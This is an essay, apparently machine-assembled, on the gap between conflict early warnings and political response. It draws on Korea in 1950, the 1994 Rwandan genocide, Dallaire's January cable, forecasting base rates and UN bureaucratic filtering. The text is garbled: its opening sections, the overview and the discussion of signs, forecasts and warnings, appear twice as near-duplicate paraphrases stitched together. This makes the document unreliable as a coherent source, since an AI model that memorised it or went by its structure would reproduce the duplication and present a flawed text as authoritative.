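# The warning-response gap in conflict and atrocity early warning

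## Early warning, response and the gap between them

In conflict research, early warning means collecting and analysing signs of coming violence and alerting those who could act while there is still time. The term covers wars between states, civil wars and mass atrocities, which are large-scale, deliberate attacks on civilians, whether or not they meet the legal definition of genocide. Governments, the United Nations and private organisations all run early-warning systems. Yet outside powers have often done little after a warning, most notoriously before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Scholars call this failure to act, or to act early or strongly enough, the warning-response gap.

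The best-known account of the gap is *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a 1997 report by Alexander George and Jane Holl for the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. Better technology has not closed the gap since. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier, and complain that even robust warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

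### Signs, forecasts and warnings

People use "warning" loosely, for almost anything that in hindsight pointed towards a disaster. Three different things hide under the word.

A sign is a piece of raw evidence that someone still has to interpret. There were two signs of war in June 1950, when North Korea moved civilians away from its border with the South and reserved its transport for military use.

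The European Union begins its yearly early-warning cycle with the Global Conflict Risk Index. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the index uses public data on matters such as repression, inequality and infant mortality to rank countries by their risk of violence several years ahead. Such a forecast is a probability, so a high ranking gives a minister no particular reason to act on any given day.

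A warning is a message telling its recipient that harm is likely unless something is done. Before February 2022, American officials warned their allies that Russia might well invade Ukraine. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that the Biden administration fully accepted its own agencies' warnings, while the French and German governments remained so unconvinced that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

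*Walk the Talk*, IFP-EW's study of the EU's arrangements, describes warning as a process that alerts decision-makers to the possible outbreak, escalation or return of violent conflict. Proctor (2024) defines it more strictly in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph on American intelligence. Recipients must understand that they are being warned, and must have the responsibility and authority to act, or advise someone who does. The sender must also try to persuade them, and should find out afterwards whether the message prompted a decision. A worrying line on a slide in a routine briefing does not meet this definition, and Proctor thinks many warnings reach officials in roughly that form, with the analyst hoping that somebody notices.

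The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a warning. If every sign counts, leaders will appear to have ignored dozens of warnings before any war. Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* that the literature has treated warning as the easy part and put too much weight on political will. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) similarly finds, in cases from Rwanda to Crimea in 2014, that writers overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. I think this complaint is fair only up to a point, since a weak warning may reflect what the sender expected the recipient to tolerate.

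## Early warning, response and the gap between them

In the study of war and mass killing, early warning means collecting and analysing signs of coming violence and alerting those who could act while there is still time. The term covers wars between states, civil wars and mass atrocities, which are large-scale, deliberate attacks on civilians, whether or not they meet the legal definition of genocide. Governments, the United Nations and private organisations all run early-warning systems. Yet outside powers have often done little after a warning, most notoriously before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. When the response is absent, late or weak, scholars call this the warning-response gap.

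George and Holl (1997) gave an influential early account of the gap in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report published by the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. Better technology has not closed the gap since. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier, and complain that even robust warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

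### Signs, forecasts and warnings

People use "warning" loosely, for almost anything that in hindsight pointed towards a disaster. It helps to separate warnings from signs and forecasts.

A sign is a piece of raw evidence that has yet to be interpreted. North Korea showed two signs of war in June 1950 when it moved civilians away from its border with the South and reserved its transport for military use.

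The European Union begins its yearly early-warning cycle with the Global Conflict Risk Index. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the index uses public data on matters such as repression, inequality and infant mortality to rank countries by their risk of violence several years ahead. Because this forecast is a probability, a high ranking gives a minister no particular reason to act on a particular day.

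A warning is a message to a recipient that harm is likely unless something is done. Before February 2022, American officials warned their allies that Russia could invade Ukraine. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that the Biden administration fully accepted its own agencies' warnings, while Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was caught in Kyiv when the invasion began.

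Some definitions of warning are stricter than others. IFP-EW's *Walk the Talk*, a study of the EU's arrangements, defines it simply as a process that alerts decision-makers to the possible outbreak, escalation or return of violent conflict. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor 2024), a monograph on American intelligence, adds conditions for both recipient and sender. The recipient must understand that the message is a warning, and must have the authority to act or advise someone who has it. The sender must try to persuade, and should find out afterwards whether the message prompted a decision. A worrying line on a slide in a routine briefing does not meet these conditions, but Proctor thinks many warnings reach officials in roughly that form, with an analyst hoping that somebody notices.

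How large the gap looks depends on how "warning" is defined. If every sign counts as a warning, then leaders ignored dozens of warnings before almost any war. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that the literature has treated warning as the easy part and put too much weight on political will. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), which covers cases from Rwanda to Crimea in 2014, similarly concludes that writers overestimate how many warnings there are and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively.

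### Two kinds of failure

When violence takes a government by surprise, either nobody detected the danger and reported it, or somebody did and the government failed to act. The Norwegian scholars Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie call the first a Type A failure and the second a Type B failure, in a collection of cases that Proctor (2025) reviewed in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. More analysts and better satellite pictures may fix a Type A failure, but they do little when a government has received a warning and doesn't act on it.

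Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, and Ikani prefers to grade a warning process from full success to complete failure on three dimensions: how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the message reached the right people, and how receptive those people were. A process can do well on one dimension and badly on another, and improving one can damage another. For instance, an analyst who simplifies a finding to get a minister's attention may make it less accurate.

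Ikani's third dimension also counts a leader as receptive if they take a warning seriously and reject it on its merits. So inaction alone doesn't prove that anyone refused to listen, and a critic also has to show how the recipients handled the warning. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) breaks the recipient's response down further. A warning may get an official's attention without changing the official's mind, or change the official's mind without leading to any preparation.

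### George and Holl on receptivity

George and Holl focus mostly on the second kind of failure. Their central idea is receptivity, a decision-maker's readiness to notice, believe and weigh a warning. They name three factors that affect whether an observer recognises a signal.

The first factor is the strength of the signal relative to the background noise, which is the irrelevant, contradictory or misleading information that arrives with the evidence that matters. Collecting more information may strengthen the signal, but it usually adds noise as well.

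Observers also interpret evidence in light of what they already expect. Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely can read troop movements as an exercise, and will want much stronger evidence before concluding that an attack is coming than someone who already feared one.

Incentives also affect whether officials recognise a signal. An official who accepts that a war is coming has to decide what to do about it, and the available choices may be expensive, unpopular or dangerous. Ikani recounts that Israel's leaders had received warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but mobilising the army would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

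This third factor explains why warning earlier does not always help. The usual advice is to warn as soon as possible, because early action is cheaper and leaves more options open. But leaders want to put off hard choices, and that is easy after an early warning, because the evidence is still thin, the danger may pass, and waiting a month seems harmless. By the time the evidence is strong, the useful options may be gone. Ikani cites the last messages about a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective military action may no longer have been possible.

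Passivity need not mean indifference, then. Officials can have several reasons for it, and more than one may apply at once:

- The warning may be wrong. A leader who acts on a false alarm can suffer as much ridicule as the expert who raised it, a point that Proctor takes from Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy.
- Earlier mistakes may have damaged the warner's credibility. French and German doubts about Ukraine owed something to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades before.
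- Crises already under way take up time and money. Monnier and colleagues find that they leave governments less willing and less able to deal with places that face only an abstract risk.
- No suitable response may be ready. A system can detect the start of violence without explaining its causes, in which case officials don't know what would help.
- A response may itself make matters worse, as Israel's leaders feared in 1973.

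These reasons apply more strongly to some dangers than to others. George and Holl think warnings of distant ethnic conflict are harder to act on than warnings of surprise attack. A state that expects an attack on its own territory knows what is at stake and has forces whose job is to meet it. Ethnic tension in a distant country may build for years, may never turn into mass killing, and may not threaten any obvious interest of the government that receives the warning. That government also has no equivalent of putting the army on alert. It may have to choose between mediation, aid, sanctions and troops, all of which have opponents and may not work. The contrast is limited, though, because governments have repeatedly failed to act on warnings of military attack too.

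### Korea, 1950

George and Holl use the Korean War to show how an existing policy can make a government less receptive to warnings. North Korea's invasion of the South on 25 June 1950 caught the United States unprepared, despite what George and Holl regard as ample warning. In their view, Washington was unreceptive because taking the danger seriously would have meant reconsidering its policy on Korea.

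That policy was to support South Korea without promising to defend it. American combat troops had left in mid-1949. On 12 January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that included Japan and the Philippines but left out both South Korea and Formosa (now Taiwan), where the losing side in China's civil war had taken refuge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) describes the pressures behind the policy. Military leaders thought their forces were spread too thin, and the administration's critics were already accusing it of having "lost China". President Truman had just ruled out military aid to Formosa. A new promise to defend South Korea would have raised the question of why Formosa should not get one too.

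*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) shows that there were plenty of warning signs before North Korea invaded the South. The CIA reported the North's military build-up month by month, and on 20 June it concluded that the North could invade at any time. Truman, Acheson and the secretary of defence all received that report. But the CIA's monthly reports also discounted an actual invasion. In a paper dated 19 June, the agency described North Korea as a Soviet satellite with no initiative of its own. It reasoned that Moscow did not want a general war and so would not provide the help needed to destroy the South Korean government. The State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services agreed.

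Truman and his advisers therefore had good evidence that the North could attack, but had been assured that it probably wouldn't. The South Korean defence ministry came closer to a strict warning on 10 May, when it said publicly that Northern troops were massing and there was a danger of invasion. Rose blames the surprise chiefly on the belief that Moscow controlled every communist decision, which fits the second of George and Holl's factors, expectations, rather than the third. The two explanations are compatible, since it is easy to hold a belief that makes an awkward policy look safe. But the analysts made the same mistake, so June 1950 is a less clear case of leaders ignoring a warning than George and Holl's account suggests.

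The autumn of the same year fits their argument better. As American and UN forces drove north, China said through the Indian ambassador in Peking that it would never allow American forces to reach its territory. Soviet and Chinese contacts also told Western diplomats in Moscow that China would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. These warnings were explicit about both the action and its consequence. Acheson told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness", and the advance continued. Chinese armies entered Korea in mid-October. However, the CIA had judged full-scale intervention improbable that year, so the leaders had some expert support for continuing the advance.

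George and Holl also conclude from Korea that the attackers miscalculated how Washington would respond. Truman did reverse the policy quickly, authorising ground troops on 30 June. The Soviet records make it uncertain whether a firm commitment in the spring would have prevented the war. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, finds that Acheson's speech had little if any effect on communist planning and that Stalin worried about American intervention until the war began. In an interview with American RadioWorks, the historian Kathryn Weathersby argued that Stalin changed his mind in early January, before the speech, probably after learning of NSC 48, a secret American paper on Asia policy. On her account, American policy did influence Stalin, though the speech did not. Historians still disagree about whether a response would have worked, but George and Holl's point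 about receptivity can stand either way.

### From the first sign to a response

In Korea most of the reports went to a single government. Warnings of mass atrocities usually pass through several organisations, and the one that knows most often cannot act.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. The UN Secretariat is the organisation's staff, led by the secretary-general, who may bring a threat to the Council's attention but cannot order states to act. Peacekeeping missions consist of soldiers, police and civilians whom the Council sends to a country under a written mandate. They often see violence coming at first hand, and they depend on member states for troops and equipment. Foreign ministries receive reports from their embassies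 and advise their governments, some of which sit on the Council.

The Egmont Institute (2013), a Belgian think tank, values journalists and the staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as aid agencies, human rights groups and research bodies, for their knowledge of particular countries. Scholars call a warning from such people to a government "outside-in", and a warning from an official to his or her superiors "inside-up".

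Between the first sign and a response, these people and organisations have to complete six steps:

1. **Detect:** someone notices the signs and understands what they may mean.
2. **Transmit:** the warning reaches a person with the authority to act, in a form that person recognises as a warning.
3. **Believe:** the recipient accepts that the danger is real.
4. **Prioritise:** the recipient puts it ahead of other business.
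5. **Decide:** those in charge choose a response, which may be a reasoned choice to do nothing.
6. **Act:** someone with the means carries out the decision in time for it to matter.

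## How accurate the warnings were: Rwanda and the record of forecasting

The simplest explanation for inaction is that the warnings were too poor to act on. This can be checked for Rwanda, because diplomats, soldiers and human rights investigators left many dated documents showing what they foresaw in the two years before April 1994.

Rwanda has a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. Belgium, the colonial power, ruled through a Tutsi aristocracy until the late 1950s, when it switched its support to the Hutu. Violence then drove well over 100,000 Tutsi into neighbouring countries. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. After nearly three years of war, the RPF and the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement, the Arusha Accords, on 4 August 1993. The accords provided for the RPF to join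 a transitional government and fill half the command posts in a merged army, and they excluded the Hutu extremists around the president from that government. Late that year the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), a peacekeeping force with an authorised strength of about 2,500, began to arrive under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire.

### What outsiders knew before April 1994

In August 1992 Joyce Leader, the deputy head of the American embassy in Kigali, cabled Washington about an extremist party linked to Habyarimana. She reported that Rwandans widely took the party's approach to ethnic relations "as a call for the extermination of Tutsis" (Lynch 2015, drawing on declassified documents).

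By early 1993 the diplomats in Kigali had much more evidence, as Adelman and Suhrke (1996) show in *Early Warning and Conflict Management*. They wrote the study for the Joint Evaluation, a review of the international response commissioned by donor governments and aid agencies. A leaked army document from September 1992 listed Tutsi who supported the RPF, people in mixed marriages, and moderate Hutu as enemies. Diplomats also heard of death squads and of a "Network Zero" around the president, which reportedly circulated death lists. In a leaked letter of March 1993, the prime minister, an opposition politician, gave details of illegal arms deliveries to civilians.

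Two human rights investigations followed. A commission formed by non-governmental organisations estimated in early 1993 that about 2,000 people had been murdered since 1990, and it documented the government's part in systematic attacks on Tutsi. Its members used the word "genocide" when briefing reporters, then left it out of the official report for fear of seeming hysterical. Bacre Waly Ndiaye, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, visited in April and published his findings in August as *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (1993). He concluded that the Tutsi victims had been attacked solely for their ethnicity and raised the question of whether the Genocide Convention applied.

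Both investigations were mainly about killings that had already happened. Ndiaye recommended steps to prevent more, but he gave the legal question only 4 of his 86 paragraphs. He also described ethnic massacres as a recurring part of Rwandan life. A Western diplomat who read the report and was later nearly killed by Hutu extremists told Adelman and Suhrke that it had hardly prepared him for what came.

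Observers interpreted the killings differently. About 300 Tutsi died in August 1992, as the first round of talks at Arusha ended, and about 300 more in January 1993, soon after the two sides agreed to share power. "We read the killings as a political negotiating tactic," one analyst said later. Others thought the extremists wanted to wreck the peace process. The Canadian ambassador saw them as attacks on the government's opponents, whatever their ethnicity.

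The purpose of the militias was just as hard to judge. The ruling party and its allies formed them in 1992, and the larger one, the *interahamwe*, trained openly. Some observers accepted the official explanation that the militias would defend the country against the RPF. According to Adelman and Suhrke, later intelligence suggested that this was their main purpose until perhaps late 1993.

A private station, Radio Mille Collines, went on air in July 1993, shortly before the peace agreement, and later called on listeners to rid the country of Tutsi. Some diplomats dismissed it because its language was so extreme, and so did the RPF. One RPF leader recalled, "What they said was so stupid; we did not take it seriously enough."

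In October 1993 Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's newly elected Hutu president, and the violence that followed killed tens of thousands of people. The murder gave Rwanda's extremists a powerful argument against sharing an army with the RPF. Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the UN secretary-general's representative in Rwanda, reported soon after his arrival that a ruthless and centrally directed "Third Force" opposed the peace. In December a senior UN official, James Jonah, told Habyarimana that the secretary-general had information about plans to kill members of the opposition, but Habyarimana denied it.

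Only one known estimate from before April came near the eventual death toll. In January 1994, a CIA desk analysis included a worst-case scenario of about half a million deaths. Adelman and Suhrke report that few officials received it. Those who did had no confirmation from people on the ground and did not take it seriously. Because the figure was a worst case, it is weak evidence that the agency expected that many deaths.

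### The cable of 11 January 1994

The best-known warning came from Dallaire himself. A senior politician had put him in touch with a man who trained the *interahamwe*. In a cable headed *Request for Protection of Informant* (1994), Dallaire passed on the man's claims to Major-General Maurice Baril, the secretary-general's military adviser in New York:

- The militia had used a demonstration the previous Saturday to try to provoke the RPF and restart the civil war. The organisers also hoped to kill some Belgian peacekeepers, so that Belgium would pull its troops out.
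- The *interahamwe* had trained 1,700 men in army camps and spread them around Kigali in groups of 40.
- The informant had orders to register every Tutsi in the city. He suspected that the purpose was extermination, and said that his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes.
- He could lead the peacekeepers to a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected him and his family.

Dallaire told UN headquarters that he intended to raid the cache within 36 hours, and asked for guidance on protecting the informant. He had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not fully rule out a trap. Headquarters forbade the raid and told him to take the matter to Habyarimana.

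Some of the informant's claims were better supported than others. He knew about the plan against the Belgians firsthand because he had run the demonstration himself, but he inferred that an extermination was planned from an order to compile lists.

UNAMIR soon confirmed part of the informant's story. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) identifies him as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze and reports that on 12 January he took a Senegalese peacekeeper into the ruling party's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles. The next night he showed peacekeepers weapons at three more places. He never produced the lists of Tutsi, and when his contacts asked for them, he asked what had become of his protection.

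Officials disagreed at the time about whether to trust Turatsinze. The French embassy found his information "serious" and "plausible", but suspected that the politician behind him might want to discredit the president. Belgian intelligence officers in Kigali vouched for a key informant, according to Adelman and Suhrke. An analyst at Belgian military intelligence in Brussels distrusted Turatsinze, and told a Belgian Senate inquiry in 1997 that a deserter was unreliable by definition.

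The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, the UN court that tried the genocide's leaders, later reviewed the evidence with more time and better access. It found that the army had indeed armed and trained the *interahamwe*, but was not convinced that the purpose was extermination rather than preparation for more war with the RPF. The judges also doubted the reported order to register all Tutsi, citing evidence that the lists covered only people suspected of working with the RPF. As Dobbs reports, the tribunal held that Turatsinze's predictions coming true in April did not prove that his information was reliable in January.

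### The last weeks

Booh-Booh cabled New York on 2 February that security was getting worse by the day. He expected more assassinations, more attacks on ethnic and political groups, and possibly direct attacks on the peacekeepers. On 23 February, after the murders of two leading politicians, Dallaire wrote that "any spark on the security side could have catastrophic consequences".

Other messages from the same days were less alarming. The independent United Nations inquiry of 1999, chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, found that Booh-Booh wrote on 24 February that he had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive for the recent violence. On 2 March Dallaire himself discounted suggestions that the latest killings in Kigali were ethnically motivated.

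Belgium went further than either man. On 25 February its foreign ministry told its UN ambassador to seek a stronger peacekeeping mission, in instructions, quoted by Lynch, that referred to a "possibility of genocide in Rwanda". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published the correspondence in English, says Belgian diplomats blamed the effort's failure on American and British opposition and on resistance within the UN Secretariat.

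The American embassy also warned Washington that massive political violence was likely. According to an account from the embassy's side in The Foreign Service Journal (2019), embassy staff did not foresee the magnitude or ferocity of the killing, and had relied more on intuition than on hard data.

The table sets out who received each item and what it pointed to.

| Date | Item | Who received it | What it pointed to |
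|---|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | Leader's cable | US State Department | Genocide, as something extremists were thought to want |
| Early 1993 | Report of the NGO commission | Donor governments, UN bodies, the press | Organised massacres, already under way |
| August 1993 | Ndiaye's report | UN Commission on Human Rights | Further massacres, with a risk of genocide |
| 1993–94 | Hate radio | Rwandan public; diplomats in Kigali | Incitement against all Tutsi, with no forecast |
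| January 1994 | CIA analysis | A small number of US officials | Up to half a million deaths, as a worst case |
| 11 January 1994 | Dallaire's cable | UN peacekeeping officials | Renewed war, murder of Belgian troops, possible extermination of Tutsi in Kigali |
| Early 1994 | Belgian intelligence reports | Belgian military headquarters; the UN | Arms caches and plans to undermine the Belgian troops |
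| 2 February 1994 | Booh-Booh's cable | Senior officials at UN headquarters | Assassinations, and attacks on ethnic groups and UNAMIR |
| 25 February 1994 | Belgian instructions | Belgium's UN ambassador, who lobbied other states and the Secretariat | Possible genocide |
| Before April 1994 | US embassy warnings | Washington | Massive political violence |

### The genocide

On the evening of 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land at Kigali. The Presidential Guard set up its first roadblock within an hour. The next day soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and later that month the Security Council cut UNAMIR to 270.

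Soldiers, militiamen and many ordinary civilians hunted down Tutsi across the country, along with Hutu who opposed the extremists. The war with the RPF resumed at the same time, and the genocide ended in July as the RPF won the war. The Carlsson inquiry estimated that approximately 800,000 people were killed in about 100 days. Adelman and Suhrke put the number between 500,000 and 800,000.

### Testing the claim that the warnings were accurate

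Turatsinze was right about much of what happened. The *interahamwe* took a leading part in the killing, the army helped, and the murder of Belgian soldiers led Belgium to withdraw. He had also told Dallaire that hostilities might resume if the political deadlock ended, and Habyarimana was flying home from a summit where he had finally committed to the transitional government when he was killed. But Turatsinze spoke only of Kigali, and gave no indication of a nationwide campaign in which most of the killers would use machetes and other simple weapons.

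Writers who agree on these facts draw different conclusions. In its history of the genocide, Human Rights Watch calls the warnings "many and convincing". It acknowledges that no single observer followed all the signs, but concludes that decision-makers knew enough to understand that disaster was coming.

Adelman and Suhrke think virtually nobody foresaw the speed, scale and thoroughness of the genocide, but that policymakers had access to enough information to see that it was possible, if anyone had put that information together. Close observers expected large-scale ethnic violence if the war resumed, which seemed likely by early 1994. Adelman and Suhrke think that expectation was reason enough for the UN to plan for the worst.

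The Carlsson inquiry puts less weight on missing knowledge. It says Ndiaye's report was largely ignored within the UN and attributes the failure fundamentally to a lack of resources and political commitment. But its conclusions also include a heading on the UN's "lack of analytical capacity", so it did not treat the information as easy to interpret.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, is the sharpest challenge to the usual view. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. A historian who searches the archives for mentions of extermination will find some, but can easily forget how they looked at the time among hundreds of other messages, including Dallaire's own doubts in March about whether the killings were ethnic.

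Meyer and his co-authors try to correct for this by separating indications from warnings. They also examine how persuasive a message was, whereas earlier writers had assumed that true messages were persuasive. On their account, a good warning includes claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what to do. They find that most of the sources other writers cite as warnings of the genocide contain no warning, and that the sources give a more ambiguous picture than those writers suggest.

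Many of the items in the table do badly on this test. The radio broadcasts and the leaked army document were only signs. The CIA analysis gave a number but little support that would persuade a sceptic. Dallaire's cable does better, since he described a threat to the UN's own soldiers and proposed a response. But that response was a raid on one arms cache, which would have looked to officials in New York like a weapons-control problem. The Belgian instructions of 25 February, less than six weeks before the killing began, come closest to meeting all three conditions. In them, Belgium named the danger, explained that it could not stand by and watch, and asked for a stronger mission.

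The RPF's behaviour supports Meyer and his co-authors. No organisation had more reason to foresee the murder of Rwanda's Tutsi, and few had better sources inside the country. Yet its leaders admitted afterwards that they had not anticipated the scale of the killing and had made no plans for it. Adelman and Suhrke suspect that motive played a part as well as thin evidence, because to take the possibility seriously, the RPF would have had to accept some responsibility for the consequences of its invasion. They see a similar reluctance in France, which had backed Habyarimana's government.

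Past massacres may also have misled people. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher 2008) describes anchoring, the habit of starting an estimate from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. Earlier ethnic massacres in Rwanda had killed hundreds or thousands of people. An estimated 10,000 Tutsi died in one wave of violence after a rebel incursion in 1963. An analyst who started from these figures and doubled or tripled them would still have greatly underestimated the death toll.

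The hindsight argument convincingly rebuts the idea that governments had many clear forecasts of genocide, but it does less to excuse their lack of a plan. A government that cannot predict 800,000 deaths can still have good reason to prepare for 10,000. Adelman and Suhrke caution readers about hindsight in *Early Warning and Response*, but they still criticize the UN for preparing nothing for a breakdown of the peace except withdrawal.

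### What the forecasting record adds

Rwanda is a famous case because genocide followed the warnings. Judging how reliable such warnings are also requires counting the places where similar signs appeared but no mass killing occurred. Few historians write about those places, but statistical forecasters have to include them.

Forecasting starts from the base rate, which is how often an event happens in general. For major armed conflicts, Woocher puts it at roughly two new ones a year worldwide over several decades. People tend to neglect base rates when they judge a particular case, and he thinks country experts are especially prone to this because they know so much about the case. Imagining a disaster in detail also makes it seem more likely. Woocher cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which analysts who worked through several scenarios gave them probabilities adding up to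 more than 100 per cent. Analysts can also underestimate events with no familiar precedent, since those who can't picture a genocide will rate it as nearly impossible.

The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks more than 160 countries by their risk of mass killing. Its model compares conditions in each country with those that preceded past mass killings. The project defines a mass killing as an armed group's deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians, within about a year, because they belong to a particular group. In its published tests on past data, about two-thirds of the countries that later had a new mass killing ranked in the top 30. One or two new mass killings begin in a typical year.

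These figures are enough to work out how often a listed country turns out to be a false alarm. Take 165 countries and an average of 1.5 new mass killings a year:

1. The top-30 list catches two-thirds of the 1.5, which is one a year.
2. The other 29 countries on the list see no new mass killing that year.
3. A listed country therefore has about a 1 in 30 chance, or 3.3 per cent.
4. The 135 unlisted countries share the remaining 0.5, which gives each of them a chance of about 0.4 per cent.

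A country on the list is thus about nine times as likely as one off it to suffer a new mass killing, but it will probably not suffer one. Over two years, with three new mass killings, two would occur in listed countries, and 28 of the 30 listed countries would see none. This treats the list as fixed and counts each country once. Changing the yearly rate makes little difference. With two new mass killings a year, between 28 and 29 of the listed countries would see none.

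A country's high risk ranking can justify cheap measures but rarely expensive ones. A foreign ministry can write contingency plans for 30 countries and send extra political officers to some of them, but it can't send peacekeeping missions to all 30 to have one in the right place.

Specific evidence can change the odds quickly, however. Suppose an informant in one of the 30 countries reports militia training and lists of victims, and such reports are ten times as common in listed countries that are about to suffer a mass killing as in those that aren't. The odds of a mass killing there then rise from 1:29 to 10:29, a probability of about 26 per cent. The factor of ten is only illustrative, as nobody has measured it for reports like Turatsinze's. This is why a report that is probably a false alarm may still deserve an urgent response, and why it is so important to find out whether the lists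 of victims exist.

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo use VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, to predict how many people will die in armed conflict each month, up to three years ahead. They score it mainly by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones, so its results can't be stated as a hit rate like the Early Warning Project's. Such models generally do best where fighting is already under way, because recent deaths are a good guide to deaths in the near future. A first outbreak or a sudden escalation is much harder to predict. Rwanda in early 1994 would have been a difficult case, because a ceasefire was largely holding between the two armies while the militias armed.

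### What a recipient could fairly infer

By the end of February 1994, an official who read the reports from Kigali could fairly have been expected to draw three conclusions. Militias close to the ruling party were armed and organised, and they might kill Tutsi and opposition politicians in large numbers. They had a motive to do so whether the peace agreement collapsed or went ahead. The peacekeepers, particularly the Belgians, were also targets.

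The same official could not reasonably have predicted 800,000 deaths in 100 days. The official could reasonably have assumed thousands from Rwanda's own history, and after the killings in Burundi a careful planner would have allowed for tens of thousands. The prospect of deaths on that scale was enough to justify trying harder to verify Turatsinze's lists and deciding in advance what UNAMIR would do if the killing started. Whether a stronger force could have stopped the killing is a separate question.

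The inaccuracy of the warnings therefore explains why the scale of the genocide came as a surprise, but not why the UN had no plan for the smaller disaster that its own people in Kigali expected. Some decision-makers, however, had not read their reports. Lynch records that the Security Council never received the contents of Dallaire's January cable, and that Colin Keating, the New Zealand diplomat who was Council president when the genocide began, did not know of Ndiaye's report.

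## How bureaucracies filter warnings before they reach senior officials

Staff in any large organisation decide which information their superiors see, and in what form. This filtering can stop a warning in four ways. Officials may not pass a message on. They may soften it, for instance by removing a request before passing the message up. They may send it to an office that handles the subject but has little power over the decision. Or the senders may censor themselves, asking for less than they think necessary because they expect a refusal.

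The UN Secretariat censored itself when it planned UNAMIR. Dallaire led a reconnaissance mission to Rwanda in August 1993, and his team estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. According to the 1999 United Nations inquiry, the Secretariat cut that figure before the Security Council saw it, because it thought the Council would never agree to so many. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548. The Secretariat was probably right about the Council, since the United States had suggested a symbolic 100 troops and even France, which wanted a UN presence, thought 1,000 would be enough.

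Dallaire's team had also missed a warning, as apparently none of them knew of Ndiaye's report on the massacres, which the UN had published that same month. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had read it. The UN's human rights centre and its peacekeeping department didn't share what they had, so the team could miss the report without anyone suppressing it.

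### The January cable in New York

Dallaire's cable about the informant reached New York at 6.45 p.m. on 10 January 1994 (already 11 January in Kigali). He addressed it only to Baril, the military adviser. Baril showed it to Kofi Annan, the head of the Department of Peacekeeping Operations and a future secretary-general; Iqbal Riza, Annan's deputy; and Hedi Annabi, who ran the department's Africa section. The two heads of the political affairs department told the inquiry they did not see it when it arrived. Boutros-Ghali's office routinely received every cable and had this one on file, but he has said nobody showed it to him until later.

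The first reply went to Booh-Booh that same evening in Annan's name, though Dobbs reports that markings on it show Riza drafted it. Riza wrote that the information was worrying but contained inconsistencies. He asked for Booh-Booh's assessment and forbade any action, even reconnaissance, until headquarters gave clear guidance.

Booh-Booh replied on 11 January that time was short because the informant had to hand out the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Dallaire was ready to rehearse the raid, carry it out with overwhelming force, and call it off at any sign of undue risk. Later that day Riza rejected the plan as clearly beyond UNAMIR's mandate. He wrote that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything "that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

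Riza instead told Dallaire and Booh-Booh to brief the Belgian, French and American ambassadors, then tell Habyarimana what they had learned about the militia's training and weapons. They were to assume he knew nothing of this and ask him to report within 48 hours on what he had done about it. If violence broke out in Kigali, the information would have to go to the Security Council.

The assumption about Habyarimana was odd, because Dallaire had complained to him about arms distribution only a week earlier and heard the same denial. This time the president seemed alarmed and promised to investigate. The head of his party reportedly responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons. Booh-Booh still thought the approach was good.

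On 2 February Booh-Booh told New York that Habyarimana had never reported back, and asked for permission to act against confirmed arms caches. The department answered the next day that UNAMIR should keep to a "monitoring function". When Dallaire tried again on 15 February, Annan questioned his plan and asked for clarifications.

Violence did break out in Kigali that month, but the department did not take the informant's claims to the Council. Council members knew in general terms that the city was becoming more dangerous, and said so in a public statement on 17 February. Two permanent members, France and the United States, had heard about the claims through their ambassadors in Kigali, but most of the others depended on the Secretariat, which did not tell them.

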